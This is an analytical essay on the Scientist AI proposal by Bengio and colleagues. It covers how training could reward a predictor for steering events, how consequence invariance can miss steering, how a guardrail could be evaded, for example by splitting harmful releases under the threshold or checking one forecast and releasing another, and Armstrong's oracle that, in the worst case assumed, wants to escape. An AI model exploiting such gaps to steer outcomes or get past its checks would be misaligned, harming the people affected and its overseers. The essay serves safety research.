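$Q_{\text{past}}$ stands for the Predictor's answers about the records, their causes and the mechanisms that explain them, and $Q_{\text{future}}$ for its answers about what happens after deployment. The first part of the loss fits the explanations to the records, and the second makes the forecasts agree with those explanations.

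Here sg stands for *stop-gradient*. Each step of training a network calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A stop-gradient makes this calculation treat some quantity as a constant. In the formula above, the forecasts are scored against the Predictor's current beliefs about the past, but training doesn't change those beliefs to lower $J_{\text{future}}$.

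A small example shows what could go wrong without it. Suppose depositors panicked after 20 percent of past warnings. Let $m$ be the Predictor's estimate of how often warnings cause panic, and let $r$ be its forecast that the next warning will. The loss on the past is $(m-0.2)^2$. For the future, suppose developers simulate what happens after a warning, with panic occurring at the rate $m$, and score the forecast by the Brier rule. The expected loss is then

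$$J_{\text{future}} = (r-m)^2 + m(1-m)$$

If training can adjust both numbers to lower the total loss, it will set $r$ equal to $m$, and the total becomes $0.04 + 0.6m$, which is smallest at $m = 0$. The Predictor then assigns zero probability to warnings causing panic, despite the evidence, because this makes the simulated future easy to forecast. A guardrail that relied on this Predictor would release warnings that start bank runs. With the stop-gradient, only the past records affect $m$, so $m$ settles at 20 percent and $r$ settles at the same value.

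So a system can have an incentive to favour predictable events even if it has never published anything. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues asked whether their system might come to behave like an agent trained in a simulated world. They answered that it has no explicit reward, considers several hypotheses at once, keeps no memory between queries and answers questions of every type. None of these properties would help in this example, where an ordinary accuracy score is enough to distort the belief, but the stop-gradient addresses the cause directly.

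Simulations can also include the system's own forecasts, which opens another path for the same temptation. Requirement 3.28 blocks it by letting no training signal pass back through a published forecast into the Predictor. Take the small shop that closes with probability $f(q) = 0.2 + 0.4q$ when a newspaper publishes $q$. If training takes the forecast's effect on the simulated shop into account, it lowers the full expected loss, $0.2 + 0.2q^2$, and pushes the forecast down to zero. If training holds the shop's chance of closing constant at each step, the slope it follows is

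$$2\big(q - f(q)\big) = 1.2q - 0.4$$

This is zero at one third, the only correct forecast. Hudson's simulated forecasters manipulated less once the updates ignored a forecast's effect on the decision, which supports the general point.

Bengio and colleagues offer the split between past and future as one sufficient way to meet the ban on outcome signals, but say they haven't yet analysed whether it also satisfies consequence invariance, their formal condition for neutral training. In practice, the separation is less clean than in the formula if one network answers questions about both the past and the future, because adjusting its weights to improve a forecast also shifts its beliefs about the past, even with a stop-gradient. The loss on the past will work against these shifts, and they aren't directed at making the future predictable. Bengio and colleagues also allow other techniques, as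 long as they prevent errors about the future from shaping the explanations of the past.

### Fixed data or a Bayesian target?

The Scientist AI's training differs from the newspaper's incentives in two ways. It replaces an ordinary scoring rule with a loss that compares the Predictor with a posterior, and it uses old records instead of live outcomes. The table shows what happens when each of these is changed separately.

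| | Fixed records | Live outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring rule | No reward for steering (a network fitted to old bank records) | Reward for steering (the newspaper and the shop) |
| Matching a posterior | No reward for steering (the Scientist AI) | Reward for steering (a Predictor tuned on the results of its forecasts) |

Consider an ordinary scoring rule on fixed records. Of the 150 banks that filed late, 60 were insolvent. If a network gives all of them the same probability $q$, its average Brier loss is

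$$(q - 0.4)^2 + 0.24$$

The unpredictability term remains but is now constant, because no forecast can change how many of those banks were insolvent. The network does best by answering 40 percent, which is also the posterior.

Fornasiere and colleagues take the same view of ordinary training on fixed data. They call a classifier trained with the logarithmic score "not goal-directed", and say the same of a language model considered purely as a predictor of its training text. They worry about language models for other reasons, such as the human goals in that text and the rewards that developers add later.

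Suppose developers train a Predictor to match the posterior perfectly, and then tune it on live outcomes. Say it gives a group of struggling banks a 45 percent chance of failure, which allows for a possible run because the Predictor has no information about what the system will publish. The developers add a correction to this number before publication, choosing the one that gives the published forecasts the lowest Brier loss.

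With no correction, depositors see a forecast of 45 percent and stay, 30 percent of the banks fail, and the expected loss is 0.2325. Subtracting 15 points makes the forecasts correct and lowers the loss to 0.21. Adding 50 points also makes the forecasts correct, but it does so by causing runs that ruin 95 percent of the banks, and it lowers the loss to 0.0475. Developers who try the whole range of corrections will therefore add 50 points, even though the posterior was exact throughout.

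Keeping live outcomes out of training is therefore the main reason the reward is absent. Bengio and colleagues come close to saying this. They warn that training the Predictor on feedback from its own use would bring back the pressure the design is meant to exclude, and they expect some non-Bayesian methods to produce predictors that also pass their formal test of neutrality.

### What the posterior adds

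One might then ask why the design needs a posterior at all, since posteriors are so hard to approximate.

Developers can bias a network even on fixed data. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose developers count one kind of case twice in the loss. If they count each insolvent bank twice, the prediction of insolvency that minimizes the loss for banks that file late rises from 40 to 57 percent. Nobody has rewarded the network for affecting a bank, but publishing 57 percent could start a run that publishing 40 percent would not. Requirement 3.34 excludes such a loss because the posterior doesn't minimize it.

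The posterior also covers questions that the records don't. Two networks could fit the 150 late filers equally well and still disagree about what would happen if the system published a 95 percent chance of failure. If no bank in the dataset ever faced such a forecast, an ordinary loss on the records can't distinguish between the networks, and which one the developers get depends on accidents of training. The posterior gives only one answer, so at least one of the two networks has a positive $J$. Uniqueness matters most here because an ordinary loss doesn't settle some questions about the system's own influence.

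Another advantage is that the posterior reflects the amount of evidence. Suppose only three banks have ever filed late and all three were insolvent. The forecast that best fits these records is 100 percent. If the prior treats every possible rate of insolvency among late filers as equally likely, the posterior probability for a fourth bank is 80 percent. This difference matters for a guardrail, which has to be cautious where data are thin, though it has little to do with rewards for steering. Fornasiere and colleagues add that when two theories explain the past equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. A system with that drive might try to run experiments on the world.

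Finally, the hypotheses behind the posterior are about causes. Banks that received gloomy forecasts in the past may have failed more often because the forecasters had spotted real weaknesses, or because the forecasts frightened depositors. A network can use the correlation to predict failures without distinguishing these explanations, but they imply very different effects for a new forecast. A posterior over causal models includes both explanations, weighted by the evidence. This advantage isn't unique to Bayesian methods, since developers could also fit a causal model with an ordinary scoring rule.

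Bengio and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their paper suggests they would probably agree that fixed data remove the direct reward, and reply that this isn't enough for a system that will be asked about unfamiliar situations. A good fit to old records guarantees little about new questions. A loss of zero under Requirement 3.34, however, means that the Predictor matches the posterior on every question it can receive. In their terms, this turns a problem of generalizing from training to deployment into a problem of optimization, which more computing power can reduce.

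This is a good reply if training brings the Predictor close to the posterior. But training may not reach the minimum of the loss, even though there is only one. Bengio and colleagues assume that training gets close enough, but don't prove it. Their Assumption 4.13 says that, as training continues, the Predictor misses the posterior by more than a shrinking margin on a share of questions that falls towards zero. Each question counts towards that share according to how often it comes up in use, so at any finite stage of training the Predictor can still make large errors on rare questions. Questions whose answers could start a bank run are likely to be rare. If the Predictor gave bad answers to a hundred questions in a million, the share would be only 0.01 percent, even if all hundred were about banks on the edge of a run.

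## Consequence invariance as a formal test of neutrality

A trained Predictor will never match the posterior exactly. Its errors might be scattered or consistently favour one outcome over another. Consequence invariance is a mathematical condition intended to rule out training that favours particular outcomes.

Fornasiere and colleagues define consequence invariance informally in terms of utility functions, which rank outcomes by how desirable they are. The trained network and each update to it must be the same whichever utility function someone picks over the effects of its predictions. They call an agent goal-directed if it "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. The formal version must specify which outcomes count as symmetric.

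### Reshuffling the future

Suppose two banks, North and South, have been alike in every respect so far. Given everything that has happened, the prior assigns these probabilities to next year:

| Next year | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both banks survive | 89% |
| Only North fails | 5% |
| Only South fails | 5% |
| Both banks fail | 1% |

Now exchange every future in which only North fails with the matching future in which only South fails. The past stays the same, and so does the probability of everything that could happen. Definition 5.1 in the paper by Bengio and colleagues covers all exchanges of this kind. A reshuffling, written $\sigma$, must be reversible, must leave every past variable unchanged, and must give each event $E$ the same prior probability as its reshuffled version:

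$$P_0(\sigma E) = P_0(E)$$

Exchanging "both survive" with "both fail" breaks the last rule, because their probabilities are 89 and 1 percent.

The "past" includes the records in the dataset, anything that might have helped to cause them, and the causal mechanisms. It therefore contains many facts that nobody observed, such as whether a bank that filed late was insolvent. The system's own forecasts belong to the future. Because the rule also applies to combinations of past and future events, two futures can be exchanged only if they are equally probable given the whole past. If North had filed its accounts late and South had filed on time, the rule would no longer allow the exchange, since late filers fail more often.

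### What has to stay the same

A reshuffling also changes questions. The exchange above turns "Will North fail?" into "Will South fail?". For any Predictor $Q$, let $\sigma Q$ be the Predictor that answers each question the way $Q$ answers the reshuffled one:

$$(\sigma Q)(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

If $Q$ gives North a 20 percent chance of failure and South 6 percent, then $\sigma Q$ gives North 6 percent and South 20 percent. Under Definition 5.2, a Predictor is consequence-invariant if $Q = \sigma Q$ for every allowed reshuffling. This Predictor is not consequence-invariant, because it gives the two banks different chances of failure.

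A loss is consequence-invariant if $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$. The posterior chance of failure is 6 percent for each bank, so if the loss is the sum of squared distances from the posterior over both questions, $Q$ and $\sigma Q$ both have a loss of 0.0196. The penalty for the mistake is the same whichever bank it favours. If developers gave errors about North double weight, the losses would be 0.0392 and 0.0196, and the loss would fail the test. The posterior would still be the only Predictor with zero loss, so a loss can have the right minimum and still penalize some errors more than others before training reaches it.

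The condition on the training process concerns single updates. Let $\nu(Q \to R)$ be the probability that one update turns a Predictor $Q$ into another Predictor $R$. The process is invariant if every allowed reshuffling leaves this probability unchanged:

$$\nu(\sigma Q \to \sigma R) = \nu(Q \to R)$$

For example, if an update has some chance of lowering the estimate for North from 20 to 15 percent, it must have the same chance of lowering the estimate for South from 20 to 15 percent when the two estimates are swapped.

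Under Requirement 5.4, the loss and the training process must be invariant, but the trained network need not be. An imperfect network will almost certainly fail the exact test, since even a difference between 6.0 percent for North and 6.1 percent for South violates it. The requirement instead provides balance across training runs. If the random starting networks are equally likely to lean towards either bank, and every update treats the two leanings alike, then training is as likely to end with a 14-point error against North as against South. A single run can still end with either error, so Bengio and colleagues need a separate argument that dangerous errors are rare.

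### Why the exact posterior passes

Proposition 5.3 states that the posterior $P_n$ is consequence-invariant. The proof rewrites the answer to a reshuffled question until it becomes the answer to the original (the symbol $\wedge$ means "and"):

$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y \wedge \sigma x \wedge D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x \wedge D_n)} = \frac{P_0(\sigma(y \wedge x \wedge D_n))}{P_0(\sigma(x \wedge D_n))} = \frac{P_0(y \wedge x \wedge D_n)}{P_0(x \wedge D_n)} = P_n(y \mid x)$$

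The first step applies the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because the dataset belongs to the past, so reshuffling the future leaves $D_n$ unchanged. The third uses the rule that reshuffling preserves prior probabilities.

This proof doesn't require the prior to be sensible, so every posterior passes the test that its own prior defines. Suppose a prior gives North a 20 percent chance of failure and South 6 percent for no good reason. Exchanging the banks then changes the probabilities, so it isn't an allowed reshuffling, and the lopsided posterior passes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition provides neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even.

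### Why a loss that rewards outcomes fails

Suppose the developers own shares in South, and they add South's chance of failing after publication to the loss. One Predictor, $Q_1$, overstates the risk at North, giving it 20 percent and South the correct 6 percent. Some of North's depositors leave, while South's chance of failing stays at 6 percent. Another Predictor, $Q_2$, makes the opposite mistake and raises South's chance to 15 percent. Both are equally far from the posterior, but their losses differ:

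$$J(Q_1) = 0.0196 + 0.06 = 0.0796 \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(Q_2) = 0.0196 + 0.15 = 0.1696$$

Since $Q_2$ is simply $\sigma Q_1$, an invariant loss would have to give both the same value.

Claim 5.5 generalizes this. Suppose two events are equally probable, and $Q_1$ has a lower loss than $Q_2$ only because publishing $Q_1$ makes the preferred event more likely. A reshuffling $\sigma$ that swaps the events also swaps which Predictor has the advantage, so $J(\sigma Q_2) < J(\sigma Q_1)$. If the loss were invariant, reshuffling wouldn't change either Predictor's loss, so $Q_2$ would have a lower loss than $Q_1$. This contradicts the assumption, so the loss can't be invariant.

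Many interesting outcomes aren't equally probable, but Bengio and colleagues can divide them into parts that are, because all randomness in their model comes from variables that behave like fair coin tosses. If a bank has a 30 percent chance of failing, a reshuffling can swap its failure with a part of its survival that also has a probability of 30 percent. The reshuffled question may be hard to put into words, because it is about a particular set of coin tosses. Bengio and colleagues present this as an informal argument, not a theorem.

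### Steering a random walk

An example from Bengio and colleagues, a *random walk* that moves up or down one step at a time, shows which kinds of steering the test excludes. Suppose a share price rises or falls by one dollar each day, and let $z$ be its distance from today's price. Traders follow the system's forecasts so closely that publishing a 70 percent chance of a rise makes the actual chance 70 percent. Any forecast is therefore correct once published, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another.

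Write the forecast as $\tfrac{1}{2} + b(z)$, where $b(z)$ is the *pull* at price $z$. Let $u$ be a random number between 0 and 1, with a new one each day. The price rises if

$$u < \tfrac{1}{2} + b(z)$$

and falls otherwise. (The direction of the inequality matters. If the price rose when $u$ was larger than the right-hand side, a positive pull would push it down, although the condition derived below would be the same.)

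Suppose the prior treats any future and its mirror image, with all rises and falls exchanged, as equally probable, and suppose no other rearrangement of prices and forecasts preserves the prior. The mirror turns a rise from +3 dollars into a fall from −3 dollars. An invariant Predictor must give these the same probability:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + b(z) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + b(-z)\right) \qquad\text{so}\qquad b(-z) = -b(z)$$

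The table shows the published chance of a rise under two pulls of 20 percentage points, one towards +5 dollars and the other towards 0.

| Price | Pull towards +5 | Pull towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 70% | 70% |
| 0 | 70% | 50% |
| +3 | 70% | 30% |
| +8 | 30% | 30% |

The pull towards +5 fails the test. Because it gives 70 percent at +3, it would have to give 30 percent at −3 to pass, and it would also have to give 50 percent at 0. The pull towards 0 passes at every price, yet it has a large effect. After 100 days, it leaves the price on average about 1 dollar from where it started, compared with about 8 dollars without any pull. A Predictor could therefore keep a share price nearly constant for months and still pass the test.

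Adding a random offset makes the test stricter. Suppose a draw after training sets the starting price, with every price equally likely. (This requires the prices to form a loop, like the hours on a clock.) If the prior over forecasts is just as even, sliding the whole future along the scale is also an allowed reshuffling. The pull must then be the same at every price, which rules out steering towards a particular price, because the prior doesn't favour one. A constant upward pull would still meet this condition, but the mirror also requires the pull to equal its own negative, so it must be zero.

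The same walk raises a doubt about the reward for accuracy. Suppose developers score the published forecasts on live outcomes with the Brier rule. A calibrated forecast of a 50 percent chance of a rise has an expected loss of 0.25, while a calibrated forecast of 95 or 5 percent has an expected loss of 0.0475. This loss rewards the system for driving the price hard in either direction, but the mirror doesn't reveal the problem because the loss doesn't favour rises over falls. The informal ban on outcome-dependent training signals excludes this loss. Other reshufflings might reveal the problem in a richer model, but Claim 5.5 only covers a preference between equally probable outcomes. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the ban and the formal condition to future work.

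### What the test can miss

The prior has to cover the system's own forecasts, because they are variables in the causal models. In the share example, the mirror exchanges a 70 percent forecast at +3 with a 30 percent forecast at −3, so it preserves the prior only if the system is equally likely to publish either one. If the prior instead makes forecasts that push the price towards +5 more probable than their mirror images, the test doesn't allow the mirror, and a system that pulls the price towards +5 can pass. This can happen even when the prior over shares and banks is balanced.

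The test also places no constraint on events that the past already determines. If the past and the laws of motion fix the date of an eclipse, no reshuffling can change it. A Predictor could therefore give the eclipse a probability of 3 percent and still satisfy consequence invariance, although training towards the posterior would penalize this error.

More generally, the test compares a Predictor's answers only with one another, not with the truth. Bengio and colleagues note that a constant Predictor passes. A Predictor that answers 90 percent to every question treats all outcomes alike, but publishing its answers unchanged would start the run on the sound bank. Any fixed distortion of the posterior also passes. A Predictor that adds 5 points to the 45 percent posterior for the struggling banks would reach the threshold for a run, even though it has no preference about banks.

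A rule designed to ignore consequences can still have harmful ones. When several forecasts would each be correct once published, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing among them without regard to their effects, for example by taking the least committal one. If that means the forecast closest to 50 percent, the rule avoids a run on the struggling bank by selecting 30 percent over 95 percent, but causes a run on the sound bank by selecting 90 percent over 2 percent.

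Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance a strong requirement that is hard to test or certify from a system's outward behaviour, and say they may eventually want a weaker version. An auditor could disprove invariance by finding two equally probable events that the system treats differently. But real banks are never identical, so a developer could usually attribute the different forecasts to some difference in the banks' pasts. Confirming invariance would mean checking every reshuffling, including many that turn a short question into a very long one. The definition requires no comparison when the Predictor can't accept the reshuffled question.

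Bengio and colleagues think it should be possible to build an invariant loss by design, partly by asking training questions evenly, so that the Predictor is trained on South as often as on North. They expect their version of this condition to satisfy Requirement 5.4 automatically. This is easy to see for a loss that adds up squared distances from the posterior, because errors about either bank then carry the same weight. It is less clear for the training process, because networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. An update may therefore correct the answer to a short question sooner than the answer to its long, reshuffled counterpart.

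### When earlier forecasts become part of the past

Bengio and colleagues allow a later training run to include the results of earlier forecasts. They don't discuss what this does to the test, but their definitions imply that it makes the test weaker. The recorded results, and the earlier forecasts that may have caused them, now count as past variables. Every reshuffling must leave them unchanged. If $G$ is the set of reshufflings allowed in the first run and $G'$ the set allowed in the second, then

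$$V_{\text{past}} \subseteq V'_{\text{past}} \qquad\text{implies}\qquad G' \subseteq G$$

where $V_{\text{past}}$ and $V'_{\text{past}}$ are the past variables in the two runs. Any Predictor that passes with the larger set $G$ also passes with $G'$, but some that fail with $G$ may pass with $G'$.

Suppose the first system's forecasts push the share price up to +5 dollars, through errors or the choice of what to publish. The developers record the new price and train again. The original mirror is no longer allowed, because it would change the past by turning the recorded +5 into −5. The second run can mirror only later price movements from +5. A Predictor that pulls the price back to +5 from both sides now passes, although the first run's test would have rejected it.

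Suppose an early forecast wrongly gives North a 20 percent chance of failure, its depositors leave, and it fails. Many of them move their savings to South. A Predictor trained on these records can give South better prospects than a reopened North and still pass the test. That prediction is justified because South is now stronger, but the test no longer distinguishes an advantage that South earned from one that an earlier forecast created.

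The struggling bank is a harder case because its two outcomes may not be equally probable even before any retraining. It fails with probability 0.3 after a forecast of 30 percent and 0.95 after a forecast of 95 percent. If the system is equally likely to publish either forecast under the prior, the bank's overall chance of failure is 62.5 percent. A reshuffling can exchange the two forecasts but not failure and survival. The first test can therefore require the Predictor to assign equal probability to the two forecasts while still allowing it to assign a higher probability to the bank's failure than to its survival.

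Now suppose the system publishes a forecast of 95 percent, the run follows, and both the forecast and the run enter the next dataset. For this bank, even exchanging the forecasts is no longer possible. If the run has also made depositors elsewhere quicker to withdraw their money, a similar bank may now face an 80 percent chance of failure, and the Predictor can report 80 percent and still pass the test.

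## How the system predicts its own influence and chooses what to publish

Whenever a forecast can affect the event it is about, a person or system must choose which forecast to release. Choosing well requires knowing what effect releasing each candidate forecast would have. An answer to "How likely is this bank to fail?" doesn't provide that information, because the question can mean three different things.

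### Averaging, learning and setting

Suppose half the cafés in a town are healthy and half are weak. A local newspaper that has seen their accounts gives each healthy café a 20 percent chance of closing and each weak one a 60 percent chance. Both forecasts are correct, but they also have a small effect on which cafés close. A café of either kind is 10 percentage points more likely to close after a forecast of 60 percent than after one of 20 percent, because the higher forecast frightens some suppliers.

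A reader who hasn't seen the accounts asks about one café. Before the paper comes out, the answer is 40 percent, the average over the two forecasts it might print. If she learns that the paper printed 60 percent, the answer rises to 60, because the café must be weak. But suppose a printer's error put the 60 there and nobody had looked at the accounts. The café is then as likely to be healthy as before. A healthy café now has a 30 percent chance of closing and a weak one has 60, so the answer is 45 percent:

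$$P(\text{closes}) = 0.40 \qquad P(\text{closes} \mid q = 0.6) = 0.60 \qquad P(\text{closes} \mid \mathrm{do}(q = 0.6)) = 0.45$$

The expression do(q) means that someone sets the forecast from outside. Setting it to 20 percent would give 35 percent, so the forecast itself accounts for only 10 points of the 40-point difference between cafés with gloomy and cheerful forecasts. The other 30 points come from the accounts.

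The scaffold, the code that decides what to publish, needs the third kind of answer because it is about to set the forecast. If it instead requested the probability after learning that a 60 percent forecast had appeared, the answer would be 60 percent, and the forecast would seem to confirm itself. A 20 percent forecast would seem to confirm itself in the same way. Both are wrong for a café whose condition nobody has checked, and if the effect grows evenly between the two values, the only correct forecast is 40 percent.

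For this reason Bengio and colleagues treat published forecasts as interventions. Requirement 3.28 says that training must teach the Predictor to answer questions of the form

$$Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(a \mid b) = q)\big)$$

where $\widetilde{Q}(a \mid b)$ is the forecast the system publishes about $a$ in context $b$. The two questions can differ, so a user could ask how a forecast about one bank would affect another. Adding do(q) may change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but must leave its beliefs about the past alone, just as the printer's error told the reader nothing about the café's accounts. The paper suggests training on questions in this notation that developers generate from small pieces of causal models.

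### A single answer for every possible forecast

The developers could instead have defined the training target as the forecast that will be correct once published. For the struggling bank, where depositors run if the forecast reaches 50 percent, both 30 and 95 percent would meet that definition, and the developers would need some other rule to choose between them.

Interventions avoid this problem. For each value of $q$, the posterior gives one probability that the bank fails under do(q). None of these probabilities depends on which forecast the system releases, so finding them doesn't require solving an equation. According to Remark 3.31, the fixed-point problem appears only when the scaffold chooses what to publish.

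The formal results don't yet cover questions about interventions, which matter most for steering. Bengio and colleagues build their language of questions in stages, starting with statements about the world, then adding statements about the system's forecasts of those, then statements about forecasts of forecasts, and so on. This language doesn't include expressions containing do(q), and they acknowledge in Remark 3.30 that such questions therefore fall outside the model as defined. The requirement that the training loss have a single minimum applies only to questions in the language. They sketch a way to add interventions and leave the details for later. They can probably close this gap, since causal models are designed to describe interventions.

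### What happens if the system publishes the averaged answer

A user will normally ask the plain question, with no do(q) in it. The Predictor's raw answer is then an average over everything the system might publish:

$$P(y) = \int_0^1 f(q)\, p(q)\, dq$$

$p(q)$ describes how likely the system is to publish each forecast. Suppose the prior treats all forecasts from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely and the data don't change this. For the small shop, with $f(q) = 0.2 + 0.4q$, the average of $f(q)$ is 40 percent. Once the newspaper prints 40 percent, the true probability is 36 percent. The forecast is 4 points too high, and the shop is slightly more likely to close than it would have been under the correct forecast of one third.

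For the struggling bank the average is

$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.625$$

Publishing the 62.5 percent estimate starts the run and raises the bank's chance of failing to 95 percent. This happens without any incentive, since the Predictor matches the posterior exactly and nobody has rewarded it for what happens to banks. Its estimate was correct for the question it received, which did not specify what the system would publish. The scaffold decided that afterwards, when it published the estimate.

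The outcome depends on the probability $r$ that the Predictor assigns to the system publishing a forecast that causes a run. The average probability of a run is $0.3 + 0.65r$, which reaches 50 percent when $r$ is about 0.31. The system will therefore cause the run if $r$ is about one in three, but not if $r$ is close to zero.

The raw answer is still correct after publication if the Predictor already assigns probability 1 to the system releasing a particular correct forecast. If that forecast is 30 percent, the Predictor answers 30, and if it is 95 percent, the Predictor answers 95. Bengio and colleagues mention a prior of this kind in a footnote to their random walk. But such a prior only hides the choice between forecasts, because whoever wrote it has decided whether the bank survives.

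### Forecasts that stay correct once published

The proposed remedy is a test for each candidate forecast. By Definition 3.41, a forecast $q$ is consistent if

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

The Predictor must still give the probability $q$ after taking into account that the system will publish $q$. The scaffold can check this by trying many values of $q$. The shop example has one solution, at one third, and the struggling bank example has two.

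The test relies on the Predictor's estimates, which may be wrong. If depositors run once the forecast reaches 25 percent, but the Predictor estimates that they run at 50 percent, a forecast of 30 percent will pass the test and cause a run.

Some events have no consistent forecast. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid cases, which leads policymakers to impose social distancing and so prevents the rise. They report that people sometimes call the impossible cases the prophet's dilemma. In a simple version, a government acts if the published chance of a new wave is 50 percent or more. The wave has a probability of 0.9 if the government does nothing and 0.1 if it acts:

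$$f(q) = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if } q < 0.5 \\ 0.1 & \text{if } q \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Any forecast below 50 percent is too low by more than 40 points, and any forecast of 50 percent or more is too high by at least 40 points. Grunberg and Modigliani's result doesn't apply here, because it requires that the public's reaction to the forecast have no sudden jumps.

| | Averaged answer | Probability after publishing it | Consistent forecasts |
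|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 40% | 36% | 33.3% |
| Struggling bank | 62.5% | 95% | 30% and 95% |
| Covid wave | 50% | 10% | none |

When no forecast is consistent, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold publish one that nearly minimizes the mismatch between $q$ and $f(q)$. For the Covid wave, the smallest mismatch is 0.4, at a forecast of exactly 50 percent. At that forecast, the government acts and the wave's probability falls to 10 percent.

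That outcome is lucky. A forecast of 49.9 percent has a mismatch of 40.1 points, only a tenth of a point worse, and leaves the chance of a wave at 90 percent. If the government acted only on forecasts above 50 percent, the best forecast would still be 50, but the government would do nothing. Because the rule considers only accuracy, the chance of a wave ends up at 10 or 90 percent depending on whether the government acts at exactly 50. In both versions the public reads a forecast that is wrong by 40 points by the system's own estimate.

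### How the scaffold chooses

Under Requirement 5.19, the scaffold must use explicit, audited criteria for every choice it makes, including the choice among several consistent forecasts. The acceptable criteria listed in the paper are the training loss, calibration on the fixed data, the size of the mismatch, standard evaluation suites, and the Predictor's estimates of harm.

Most of these criteria can't help choose between the 30 percent and 95 percent forecasts about the bank. The training loss, calibration and evaluation suites measure how good the Predictor is, and the same Predictor produces both forecasts. The mismatch is zero for both. Only predicted harm differs, and it is lower for the 30 percent forecast.

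Using the mismatch as a tie-breaker could even cause harm. Suppose the scaffold publishes only multiples of 5 percent, and the bank's risk without a run is 32 percent instead of 30. A forecast of 30 percent would then be off by 2 points, while a forecast of 95 percent would be exact. The rule would therefore select 95 percent, and publishing that forecast would start the run.

The method of searching for a consistent forecast also matters. A programmer might start with a guess, ask the Predictor what would happen if the system published it, use the answer as the next guess, and repeat until the number stops changing. This works for the shop from any starting point. For the struggling bank, starting at 40 percent leads to 30 percent, while starting at 50 percent leads to 95 percent. An auditor could easily miss that starting at 50 percent causes a run, because 50 percent looks neutral. Requirement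 5.19 covers the starting guess because it applies to every selection step, but the auditor has to recognize that choosing the guess is one of those steps.

Publishing the least committal forecast, as Fornasiere and colleagues suggest, rescues the struggling bank but starts a run on the sound one. Choosing the forecast predicted to cause the least harm protects both banks, but it requires a definition of harm.

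In Heitzig's startup example, the scaffold should publish the 90 percent forecast if the harm to avoid is the startup failing. If the harm to avoid is investors losing money, publishing the 10 percent forecast may be best, because hardly anyone will then invest. Even if the Predictor estimated the probability of each harm perfectly, those estimates would not determine which harm to minimize.

Bengio and colleagues agree that people must make this decision and that it is very hard. They say that a definition of harm robust enough to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem. They don't think their design needs one that robust, because the definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis, never the training. This argument is convincing for a guardrail that only blocks answers. It is slightly less convincing for a scaffold that ranks forecasts by predicted harm,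 because ranking optimizes against the definition, though usually over only two or three candidates.

### The guardrail's test

Once the scaffold has chosen a forecast, the guardrail measures how much publishing it would add to the risk of a harm $H$, compared with silence. It works in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

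$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P(H \mid \mathrm{do}(q))}{1 - P(H \mid \mathrm{do}(q))} - \ln\frac{P(H \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{silence}))}{1 - P(H \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{silence}))}$$

The Predictor supplies both probabilities. If $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, which the designers set, the guardrail withholds the forecast.

Let $H$ be the failure of the struggling bank, and suppose silence leaves the risk at 30 percent. Publishing 95 percent gives

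$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 2.94 + 0.85 \approx 3.8$$

The odds of failure grow about 44-fold, so any reasonable threshold would block the forecast. Publishing 30 percent changes nothing and gives zero.

Measuring changes in log-odds makes the test strict about rare disasters. Raising a risk from 0.1 to 1 percent adds 2.3 to its log-odds, while raising it from 30 to 50 percent adds only 0.85. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first increase and allow the second. It would also allow ten forecasts that each add 0.38, though together they could raise the bank's risk from 30 to 95 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that releases that pass individually might be harmful in combination, and they list ways of budgeting the total risk as future work.

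The comparison also assumes that silence is safe. Suppose the system normally publishes a forecast for every bank but one day omits this one. Depositors might take the omission as bad news, which might raise the risk to 90 percent. The forecast of 95 percent then has a $\Delta$ of 0.75, so it passes when the threshold is 1. A forecast of 30 percent would also pass and would be far better, so the outcome depends on how the scaffold chooses between them.

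The paper's definitions also differ on which forecast the guardrail examines. Definition 5.9 calculates the harm from publishing the scaffold's consistent forecast. But the guarded system in Definition 5.11, which the safety theorem applies to, releases the Predictor's raw answer. The version dated 14 July contains both definitions.

Read literally, Definition 5.11 lets the guardrail check one forecast and release another, which defeats the test. For the struggling bank with a uniform prior over forecasts, the guardrail could check the consistent forecast of 30 percent, find no added harm, and then release the averaged answer of 62.5 percent, which starts the bank run. This could happen even if the Predictor matched the posterior perfectly. The safety argument separately assumes that the exact posterior is safe behind its guardrail, and on this reading the bank would be a counterexample.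 The mismatch is probably a mistake, because elsewhere the paper describes the scaffold as publishing a consistent forecast. Changing Definition 5.11 to release the forecast that the guardrail checked would fix the mismatch.

### Asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer

An older proposal, from Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), avoids the choice among consistent forecasts by asking a different question. An *Oracle* is an AI that can act only by answering questions. As a worst case, they assume it is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could say something that would get it released.

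Their counterfactual Oracle works as follows. After it answers, a random draw with a small probability triggers an *erasure*. If that happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and pays the Oracle by a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the Oracle gets nothing and its operators switch it off before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

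$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity in question, $S$ is the scoring rule, and $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise.

The Oracle can receive a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. This removes the incentive to steer even though the Oracle is scored on live outcomes. The Scientist AI's developers, by contrast, have to keep live outcomes out of training.

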